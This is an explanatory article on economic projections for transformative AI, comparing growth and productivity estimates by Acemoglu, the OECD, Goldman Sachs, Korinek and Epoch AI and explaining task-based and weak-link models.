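# Economic projections for transformative AI: growth, jobs, and whether safety plans depend on them

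## What the projections measure

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by doing most of the work that people now do. Since 2023, economists, banks, international organisations and AI research groups have tried to estimate how such systems, or the weaker ones already on sale, will affect economic growth and jobs. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of estimates at 0.1% to 30% of extra growth a year over a decade. Few people would notice any change in their income at the low end, while the economy would double in less than three years at the high end. These estimates also matter for AI safety if plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI rely on fast economic change.

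Some of the spread among projections is disagreement, but much of it comes from authors measuring different quantities over different periods, and from readers comparing the numbers as if they measured the same thing.

### Growth, productivity and the income of workers

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, US growth has averaged about 3% since 1947. Forecasters expect slower growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI company staff and others, reports a typical forecast of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

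Because growth compounds, a small difference in the annual rate eventually makes a large difference in the size of the economy. An economy growing at rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. That is about 29 years at 2.4% annual growth, 5 years at 15%, and 2.6 years at 30%.

Most of the cautious projections concern productivity and not GDP itself. Labour productivity is GDP per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more machines and software to work with, which economists call capital deepening, or because the same labour and capital yield more. The second part is total factor productivity (TFP); OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) uses the name multifactor productivity for it. In the standard accounting,

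growth in output per hour = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour).

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60% in the models discussed here. It can fall even as a country grows richer. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), US output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, while the labour share drops from 60% to 45%. Together, these changes leave workers as a group earning about 1% less than they would have without AI.

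For jobs, many authors use the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, now about 62% in the United States. This rate falls when displaced workers give up looking for work, whereas the unemployment rate stops counting them.

The largest disagreements depend on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose that output depends on two equally important tasks, and AI multiplies the supply of the first by ten while the supply of the second stays the same. With an elasticity of one, output roughly triples, and it keeps rising as the supply of the first task grows. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by about 80%, and even an unlimited supply of the first task could not more than double it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, as does *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh,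 2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI able to perform every task that humans can. Published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of one.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect makes an economy richer once, while a growth effect makes it grow faster permanently. The two can be hard to tell apart over ten years, but they diverge a great deal over longer periods.

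*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises an example by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that shows how a one-time productivity gain differs from a lasting rise in growth. In the example, generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy, so productivity rises by 18%. Spread over a decade, that adds nearly 1.7 points to growth each year, but in the eleventh year growth returns to its old rate. If the old rate was 1.5%, productivity after twenty years is a little under 60% higher than at the start, compared with roughly a third higher without AI. If more productive researchers also innovate faster, and this adds another point of growth a year, output nearly doubles in twenty years and the gap with the no-AI path keeps widening.

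Economists disagree about whether faster research has a lasting effect on growth. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate.

### Putting the figures in one unit

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He bases this on the share of tasks AI affects and the average cost saving on each. The upper bound in the April 2024 draft was 0.71%, which also comes to about 0.07 points a year.

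That is a TFP figure, while most other estimates are of labour productivity. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, so firms add capital. If capital ends up growing at the same rate as output, the equation above implies that labour productivity growth equals TFP growth divided by the labour share. With a share of 60%, Acemoglu's 0.07 becomes 0.12, the figure the OECD gives when citing his paper. The conversion adds more to larger estimates. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, reports the same result as 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

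The table gives five well-known figures, with the quantity that each original reports.

| Source | Date | Horizon | What the original reports | Extra growth a year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024, published 2025 | 10 years | US TFP, at most 0.66% in total | about 0.07 (about 0.12 as labour productivity) |
| OECD (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues) | 2025 | 10 years | US and UK labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 |
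| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues) | March 2023 | 10 years after widespread adoption | US labour productivity | just under 1.5 |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | after full automation, 20 years from the start | output growth of 18%, against about 2% in business as usual | about 16 |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | by 2035 | world output growth of about 30%, against about 3% recently | about 27 |

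The OECD row comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025). The Goldman Sachs row comes from the bank's report *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues. The figure for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is from the default run of its model, as Cunningham reports it. That figure is at the usual threshold for "explosive growth", about ten times the recent growth rate.

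The first three rows can be compared with recent productivity growth. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) cites an OECD average of 0.6% a year for labour productivity growth in the G7 countries between 2014 and 2023, so the top OECD estimate would triple that pace. In the United States, labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2024 and about 1.7% in 2025. An extra 1.3% on a US economy of $32 trillion is $416 billion after one year, and an extra 0.07% is about $22 billion.

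The last two rows need more care because Korinek and Suh's 18% and Epoch AI's 30% are growth rates that the economy reaches after a long climb, while the first three figures are averages over a decade. AI Frontiers' "quadrillion dollars" is roughly the total extra output over ten years if the US economy grows at 30% from the first year, which is much more than Epoch AI's model implies. The same article gives the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold, but this divides a yearly rate (18) by a ten-year total (0.71). The ratio is above 200 if both figures are yearly and count only extra growth, and about 130 if Acemoglu's figure is also converted to labour productivity.

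Elsewhere, mixing units exaggerates a gap. AI Frontiers compares Goldman Sachs' 1.5 with an OECD figure of barely 0.5 and attributes the difference to differing views on how fast institutions adapt. But the lower figure looks like the OECD's 2024 estimate for TFP. The OECD's range for labour productivity now reaches 1.3.

### Three questions in one number

Every row in the table depends on three questions: what AI will be able to do, how widely firms and workers will adopt it, and how adoption will affect output and jobs. Karger and colleagues call such projections joint forecasts of capability and diffusion, and say that public debate tends to conflate the questions, which seems right. For example, one economist may expect very capable AI that few firms manage to use, while another expects mediocre AI in every office. Both may project one extra percentage point of growth, but they would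 draw opposite conclusions from news of a much better model.

For the OECD estimates, Filippucci and colleagues multiply the gain per task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by the share of firms that adopt it. An exposed task is one that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Their slow scenario assumes that AI spreads as electricity did and has roughly the abilities of 2023 language models, which yields at most 0.4 points a year. Their middle scenario assumes that AI spreads as computers and the internet did and that the software around the models is better, which raises the maximum to 1.0. With the same abilities but adoption at the speed of mobile phones, the maximum is 1.3. Only this last increase of 0.3 points comes from faster adoption alone, since the middle scenario differs from the slow one in both adoption and abilities.

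Exposure to automation is the measure most often mistaken for a forecast of job losses. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation, and that about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree. But in their illustration of what might follow, AI would replace only 7% of US employment, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

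Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has three modules, which turn investment into computing power, computing power into automated tasks, and automation into output. None of them represents a firm deciding whether to buy, reorganise or wait. Instead, a single hypothetical planner allocates resources for the whole economy, which removes many of the delays that the OECD's adoption curves are meant to capture.

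### Scenarios and forecasts

The table contains both scenarios, which show what follows from stated assumptions, and forecasts, which give what their authors expect to happen. Korinek and Suh's 18% comes from a scenario in which full automation arrives within twenty years, and they do not assign that scenario a probability. Korinek and colleagues likewise say that their three scenarios for 2030 are not predictions. Writing for the International Monetary Fund, Korinek recommends scenarios because they help policymakers draw up contingency plans for several outcomes.

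A scenario can mislead readers when it is quoted without its assumptions. Cunningham records that Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, does not personally predict 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years. The 30% figure comes from the model's default settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* lists some of the model's outputs as unrealistic, including an immediate jump in AI investment to 20% of world output under the same settings. The 30% figure is therefore better evidence about what the assumptions imply than about the economy in 2035.

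Goldman Sachs has published both an estimate of AI's potential and a forecast. The 1.5-point figure describes potential gains over ten years, starting once adoption is widespread, and has no date attached. *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* estimates a boost to US growth of 0.4 points by 2034. The smaller figure is what Goldman Sachs expected for the coming decade, though people usually quote the larger one.

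Karger and colleagues' study falls between the two kinds. It asked for ordinary forecasts and for forecasts of growth if AI reached a given level of ability by 2030. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use. This design separates doubts about the technology from doubts about the economy's response to it.

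### What GDP leaves out

GDP values things at their price, so a free service adds little to it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* points out that GDP excludes unpaid childcare and volunteering, while repairs after an accident or a flood can raise it. Korinek and colleagues therefore assign no value to the use of AI at home.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure part of the gap. They asked US users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a random payment of $1 to $500. From the answers, they estimated that users would need an average of $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, the later figure gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. The surplus was $116 billion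 in 2025, when consumer revenue from these tools was estimated at about $14 billion worldwide. By July 2026 the Stanford estimate had reached $183 billion, with more users but a slightly lower value per user.

These totals depend heavily on a minority of users who value the tools highly. The median user in March 2026 wanted only about $11 to give up the tools for a month, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. But 12% of respondents refused even $500, so the cap may leave out some value. The answers were also hypothetical, since respondents didn't have to give up access.

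Taken at face value, the rise of $56 billion in eight months equals almost 0.2% of US GDP, more than Acemoglu's estimate adds in a year. The comparison is loose, because every other product also brings a surplus that GDP doesn't count. Still, it suggests that the unmeasured benefit could be as large as the measured one for the smallest projections, though it would hardly matter for those with 16 or 27 percentage points of extra growth.

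Improvements in quality are even harder to measure. *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reviews work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when the gain is better work, saved time or output that markets price poorly. If a lawyer writes a better contract for the same fee, measured revenue does not rise. Firms that adopt AI also spend heavily on training and reorganising their work. The statistics record these investments badly, so measured productivity can stagnate or dip before it rises. New international accounting rules cover more of this spending, but the OECD does not expect broad cross-country data under them before the early 2030s.

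Some omissions make AI's effects look better than they are. Standard productivity measures do not subtract the emissions of data centres, and the surplus estimate of Brynjolfsson and colleagues leaves out digital addiction and the loss of expertise. Korinek and colleagues exclude catastrophic risks from their framework, so their modest scenario is modest only in its effects on output and employment.

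## The case for small or moderate gains

Most of the projections below two percentage points a year come from counting tasks. Economists estimate how much of the economy's work AI can affect and how much cheaper that work becomes, then add up the savings. The method is simple, but a theorem supports it. Its projections are also easy to inspect, because a critic has to say which of a few inputs is wrong.

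### From savings on tasks to national productivity

The theorem bears the name of the economist Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. It concerns an economy with competitive markets, in which firms already produce as cheaply as they can. Let s be the spending on a task as a share of GDP, and c the fraction by which AI lowers the cost of that task. If everyone carried on exactly as before, the cost of producing today's output would fall by s × c, summed over all tasks. Firms would not carry on exactly as before, because they would shift towards the tasks that had become cheap. But for a firm that has already minimised its costs, the last dollar spent on one task yields as much as the last dollar spent on any other, so moving a little money between tasks gains almost nothing. For small savings one can ignore the reshuffling, which leaves

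TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × cost saving on the task).

Cutting the cost of work that makes up 5% of GDP by 10% raises total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.5%, whether the work is bookkeeping or driving lorries. For small savings, this holds regardless of how the tasks combine in production.

Acemoglu applies the theorem to AI by splitting each of the two terms in two:

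TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost of those tasks.

The first two factors give the part of the economy in which AI lowers costs, and the last two give the size of the saving there. Labour's share is included because the experiments measure savings in workers' time, while tasks also use equipment and office space, which AI does not make cheaper.

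His inputs are 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%. Multiplying the first two gives 4.6% of GDP, or about $1.5 trillion of work in a $32 trillion economy. Multiplying the other two gives a saving of 14.4% on that work, worth about $210 billion a year once firms have made all the changes. That is 0.66% of GDP, his estimate of the total gain over ten years.

### One formula, two answers

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with different numbers. They multiply 60% × 50% × 40% × 57% to get 6.8% over ten years, which they report as 0.68 percentage points a year. This figure is easy to confuse with Acemoglu's 0.66, which covers a whole decade.

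MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, compares the two lists of inputs. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes when one input at a time is changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
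| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of task cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

In proportional terms, exposure accounts for almost half of the tenfold gap and the profitable share for another third. The labour share hardly matters. Aghion and Bunel took their 57% labour share from Acemoglu's 2024 draft, and with that value, his other inputs give the draft's 0.71%.

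The exposure figures come from studies that measured different things. Acemoglu's 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each work task a language model could do. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who rated the abilities that occupations require. The 60% is a share of tasks, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the share of GDP is similar. They also cite Gmyrek and colleagues, who rated tasks and found 18.5% for rich countries.

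The estimate of about 20% from rating tasks, compared with 60% from rating abilities, depends on a disputed reading of the data. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon (2025) reanalyzed the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and got 40%. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five groups, according to whether AI could do none of the work, up to 50%, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, or all of it. For convenience, they also gave the groups scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu misread these scores as the percentage of the work AI could do. He therefore left out the middle group, because he counted only tasks above one half. He also gave the next group a weight of 75%, where Arnon uses 95%.

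Arnon's reading is closer to the original definitions, and weighting by the raw scores gives nearly the same figure, 38%. If exposure were 40% and Acemoglu's other inputs were unchanged, his estimate of the ten-year gain would be 1.3%.

Both values for the profitable share are based on one study, in which Svanberg and colleagues asked when it would be profitable for US firms to use computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. At the costs of the time, it was profitable for 23% of the relevant tasks. Acemoglu uses that figure, which assumes that AI gets no cheaper for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that costs fall by 22% a year, the recent trend in the price of computing, which gives a share of about 50% after a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80%. Some fall in cost is surely more realistic than none. But neither value is based much on language models,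 which Aghion and Bunel acknowledge as a weakness of the source.

The third input depends on which experiments one averages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-service staff by 14%, and Noy and Zhang found a 40% gain in professional writing. Acemoglu averages the two to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel use 25% for customer service, because the effect grew over the first months, and add a study by Peng and colleagues in which programmers worked 56% faster, which brings their average to 40%. Acemoglu left the programming study out because its task was too narrow, and later evidence supports him. A 2025 study of the same coding assistant, which Arnon cites, found that developers completed 26% more tasks. Arnon's average across seven studies is about 25%.

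Each paper seems right about at least one input. With Arnon's 40% for exposure, Aghion and Bunel's 50% for profitability and Acemoglu's values for the other two inputs, the formula gives 2.9% over ten years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate and less than half of Aghion and Bunel's.

Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% may be too high. He argues that the experiments studied tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, such as writing a program that can be tested within seconds. Many of the tasks that AI would have to take on later are hard to learn. When a manager chooses whom to promote, for example, the right decision depends on a great deal of context, and no objective outcome shows who decided well. A system can learn from records of such decisions what people did, but the records contain little that would help it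 do better. Allowing for hard tasks lowers his estimate to below 0.53%. This is equivalent to lowering the average labour saving from 27% to about 22%, a much smaller change than the one that follows from rereading the exposure data.

### Electricity and computers

In their other approach, Aghion and Bunel look at the effects of earlier technologies instead of at tasks. Economists call technologies such as electricity general-purpose technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) list three marks of one: it spreads widely, it leads to further inventions, and its core technology keeps improving. They think AI appears to have all three.

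Aghion and Bunel compare growth in labour productivity before, during and after two such waves. In Europe it was 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913, 3.1% from 1921 to 1932, when factories were adopting electricity, and 1.4% from 1933 to 1938. In the United States it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% as computers and the internet spread between 1996 and 2007, then fell to 1.0%. If AI resembles electricity, it would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth, and if it resembles computers, 0.8. Converted to labour productivity growth, the 0.68 from the task formula becomes about 1.1, so their two methods agree more closely than they first appear to.

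In both cases, growth afterwards was lower than before the wave began, and Aghion and Bunel expect the gain from adopting AI to be temporary too.

The history also shows why gains come late. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along a central shaft. Owners could rearrange the floor and build assembly lines only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let each machine run on its own. The comparison is a better guide to the size of AI's gains than to their date, because the date depends on when the thirty years start. Aghion and Bunel start them in the 1990s, with the rise of machine learning, and so expect the gains soon. Starting at the release of ChatGPT in 2022, as Arnon does for his adoption curves, would put the gains in the 2050s.

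The comparison with past technologies gives only a rough estimate of the size of AI's gains. It attributes the whole acceleration to one technology, although Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war. (Aghion and Bunel exclude 1914 to 1920 for this reason, which may not be enough.) It also considers only two technologies, both great successes. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites work by Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, although major inventions arrived throughout. If AI fits this pattern, it might largely replace the contribution of older technologies as that contribution fades, and total growth would barely change.

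Aghion and Bunel also caution that the gains from AI could be smaller than they estimate if competition is weak. Some economists blame the slowdown after the computer boom on a few very large technology companies, whose growth discouraged new firms from entering. With AI, large companies control much of the data and computing power from the start.

### The moderate projections and their revisions

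The best-known moderate figure, Goldman Sachs' 1.5 percentage points, comes from a simpler calculation than Hulten's theorem. The bank's economists start from the split mentioned earlier, in which AI replaces 7% of US employment and assists 63%. In their calculation, assisted workers produce more in the same hours, and most displaced workers find other jobs and add to output there. Counting that added output is part of why the figure is high. The estimate also assumes widespread adoption, whereas Acemoglu limits the gain to uses that are already profitable.

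The OECD's economists keep closer to the task method, but they estimate the gain in each industry and feed the results into a model of how industries buy from one another. In the model, cheaper legal work also lowers costs for manufacturers that use lawyers, for example. Their estimates have risen. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and gains up to 50% smaller for other G7 economies.

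*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), the latest version of the OECD estimate, covers 65 US industries and finds productivity gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment keeps pace, labour productivity would gain about 1.5 points a year, which matches Goldman Sachs's estimate. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

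Arnon's projection for Penn Wharton is much lower, although he doubles Acemoglu's exposure figure. He keeps Acemoglu's estimate that AI can profitably do 23% of exposed tasks, so AI affects just under 10% of GDP at first and about 15% after two decades. He lets the labour saving grow from 25% to 40%. He then multiplies the result by an adoption curve based on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud services. Ten years after launch, between 40% and 50% of workers used such technologies at work, and adoption slowed sharply after that. Generative AI started somewhat faster, with 26% of US workers using it on the job in late 2024.

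AI's projected contribution to TFP growth rises and then fades. It is 0.01 percentage points in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, peaks at about 0.2 in 2032, and falls to half that by the end of the 2030s. AI raises the level of productivity but barely changes its long-run growth rate, leaving productivity 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would have been without AI, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

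A permanent addition of just under 0.04 points a year remains, because the industries most exposed to AI also have faster underlying productivity growth and Arnon expects them to become a larger part of the economy. Filippucci and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards industries with slow productivity growth because their prices rise relative to everything else. Which happens depends on how much more people buy of whatever gets cheaper.

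An estimate based on recent investment in software, research and other intangible assets gives a result near the top of the moderate range. The economist Jonathan Haskel described it in a 2026 talk announced by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. The estimated gain in labour productivity is up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, where such investment has contributed less to growth.

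The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the economic baseline that the US Congress uses, now includes a small boost from AI in its projections. CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to help speed up productivity growth in the coming years, partly offsetting the slow growth of an ageing workforce. Dynan and colleagues put the assumed boost at 0.1 percentage points a year of TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy. According to Fortune (2026), this leaves output 1% higher in 2036. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average real GDP growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, so AI accounts for roughly 0.1 percentage points of that.

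Douglas Elmendorf, who co-wrote the fiscal paper and once directed the budget office, would assume a larger gain, but he doubts that anyone can know the true number, Columbia Gorge News reports. In the paper, an extra 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth a year, on top of the official assumption, makes GDP about 5% larger after one decade and 16% larger after three. It also leaves federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years than it would otherwise be, which is about half the rise that the budget office projects. Much of that improvement depends on Congress letting public spending grow more slowly than national income, which Dynan and colleagues think may not happen. Still, a gain of this size would be one of the most important influences on the federal budget, even though it is far too small to count as transformative.

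Dynan and colleagues also say that public resistance could keep the effect small even if the technology is good. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

### Where the formula stops working

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, but the error is small for the inputs discussed so far. Aghion and Bunel's numbers imply a 23% saving on 30% of GDP, for which the formula gives a gain of 6.8%. A full calculation gives 7.3% if the elasticity of substitution is zero and 8.1% if it is one. The tenfold gap between the two papers therefore comes from their inputs.

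When savings are large, however, the gain depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the formula leaves out. Suppose AI made the same 30% of GDP 90% cheaper. The formula gives a gain of 27%. With an elasticity of one, output would double. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by 58%, and if tasks could not replace each other at all, it would rise by 37%.

The formula could never have produced explosive growth, because it assumes from the start that the change is small. If every task in the economy were exposed to AI and every use of AI were profitable, a 40% labour saving would raise TFP by 23% in ten years, or about 2% a year. Even if AI did all labour at no cost, TFP would rise by 57% over the decade, which is under 5% a year. A small result from this method will therefore not persuade someone who expects 30% growth.

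The formula also leaves out some of the ways AI could raise productivity. Acemoglu's underlying model includes four: AI can take over tasks from workers, help workers with the tasks they keep, improve work that machines already do, and create new tasks. His headline estimate counts only the first two. He leaves out the third because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier machines and software took over. He dismisses it too quickly, because the methods behind chatbots are also used in fraud detection, search engines and robots, where machines were already doing the work.

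He replies that some new tasks will be harmful, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online. He estimates that manipulative uses of AI could add 2% to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72%. This is a good reason not to treat GDP as a measure of welfare, but it is a poor defence of the projection, because a 2% addition to GDP is three times the gain he reports.

The last omission is AI's effect on research, which could keep growth higher after adoption is complete. Acemoglu considers large scientific advances from AI unlikely to matter within ten years. Aghion and Bunel take this possibility more seriously and say their estimate may be a lower bound because of it, but they don't quantify the effect. They also point out that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. Acemoglu's position is easier to defend if it rests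 on such delays than if it rests on limits to what AI can contribute to science, because models have become much better at scientific work since he wrote. Arnon also leaves out research, along with new products and changes in quality, and says AI's effect on innovation could be positive or negative.

A separate problem is that the exposure ratings, which Arnon was still using in 2025, describe what language models could do in 2023. This may matter less than one would expect, because exposure was already high in office work (76% of tasks in administrative jobs and 63% in computing and mathematics) and low in manual work (9% in construction). Better language models can raise the office figures only so far, and they do little to raise the construction figure, which would require better robots. When Arnon also counts tasks of which AI can do less than half, exposure rises from 40% to 48%, and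 the gain by 2075 rises from 3.7% to 4.4%.

The estimates of labour savings have held up less well. Six of the seven studies in Arnon's average tested tools that help a person who still does the job. In the seventh, an AI voice agent conducted job interviews, but the researchers measured how many applicants started work and stayed, rather than cost savings. None of the seven measured costs when a system completes a long piece of work on its own. The saving could then be most of the wage, less the price of computing and of checking the result. A figure of 25% or 40% would then be far too low for those tasks, though it might still describe the average firm, since Carollo and colleagues found in mid-2026 that most US firms used AI lightly or not at all.

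Korinek and colleagues vary these inputs in their 2026 scenarios and get results from 0.7% to 13.4% over six years, according to MIT Stone Center. Acemoglu's 0.66% is best read as an estimate of what the chatbots and coding assistants of 2023 would have added if they had never improved or become cheaper. It is probably too low as a forecast for the decade. The moderate estimates, from about 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP a year, allow for falling costs and wider use, but they also assume that AI makes a limited set of tasks somewhat cheaper. If AI makes many tasks almost free, growth will depend on the tasks that remain expensive.

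## The case that hard-to-automate tasks keep growth slow

Some economists expect AI to become very capable but still expect growth to speed up only gradually. They argue that if production needs every task on a long list, the tasks that machines cannot yet do will hold back total output, however cheap the others become and however many firms use AI. The best-known advocate of this view is Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it may well speed up growth, but he expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks.

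### From Baumol's cost disease to weak links

The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the economist William Baumol studied why live performances kept getting more expensive. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven string quartet today as they did in his time, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Musicians would leave for other jobs if their pay didn't keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

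Cost disease also slows the growth of the whole economy, because overall productivity growth is an average across industries, weighted by spending. If productivity rises by 4% a year in manufacturing and not at all in care work, and each accounts for half of spending, overall growth is 2%. If manufactured goods then become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, overall growth falls to 0.4%, even though manufacturing productivity is still rising by 4% a year.

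Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Jones (2025) presents their argument, AI is the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation, after textile looms, steam engines and computers. In their model, automating a task raises output by freeing workers for the remaining ones. But automated tasks become cheap and make up a smaller share of the economy. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, these effects can balance, and growth stays steady while machines do more of the work. Explosive growth becomes possible if machines take over every task in both research and the production of goods.

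This would explain why US income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year since 1870. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet productivity hasn't risen nearly as much because people still have to decide what to compute. He also argues that new ideas are getting harder to find, so an economy has to keep expanding research just to maintain 2% growth.

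### What a free task is worth

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have turned the argument into numbers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set σ below one, which makes both exponents negative. A task in unlimited supply then adds nothing to the sum in brackets, a scarce task adds a lot, and a smaller sum means more output. If every task but one were unlimited, output would equal the amount of the one that was left.

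Essential tasks that limit output in this way are called weak links. The idea draws heavily on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In a competitive economy, each task's share of the sum equals its share of national income. Suppose that a task with income share s becomes free and unlimited, while the inputs to all other tasks stay the same. Its term disappears, which leaves 1 − s of the old sum, and output rises by a factor of

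(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy and to other elasticities.

| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of GDP | Output afterwards, σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
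| Software | 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything but a few tasks | 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's example of AI that can do anything a remote worker does with a computer. They assume such work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. If AI made this work infinitely productive, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3.

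The gain is so small partly because the formula keeps the inputs to other tasks fixed, so the displaced office workers do nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48% at σ = 0.3, before any new investment. Many office workers would make poor electricians, so the true initial gain is probably between 19% and 48%. Even 19% would be very large by historical standards, but the gain would happen only once.

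The result depends even more on the elasticity, σ. At σ = 1, making any task unlimited would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because of studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. In a review, Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3, while Young finds 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ because firms in the studies could also change which tasks they gave to machines, which makes substitution look easier. That argument supports a value below one but leaves a wide range. At 0.7, free cognitive work would raise output by about 160%.

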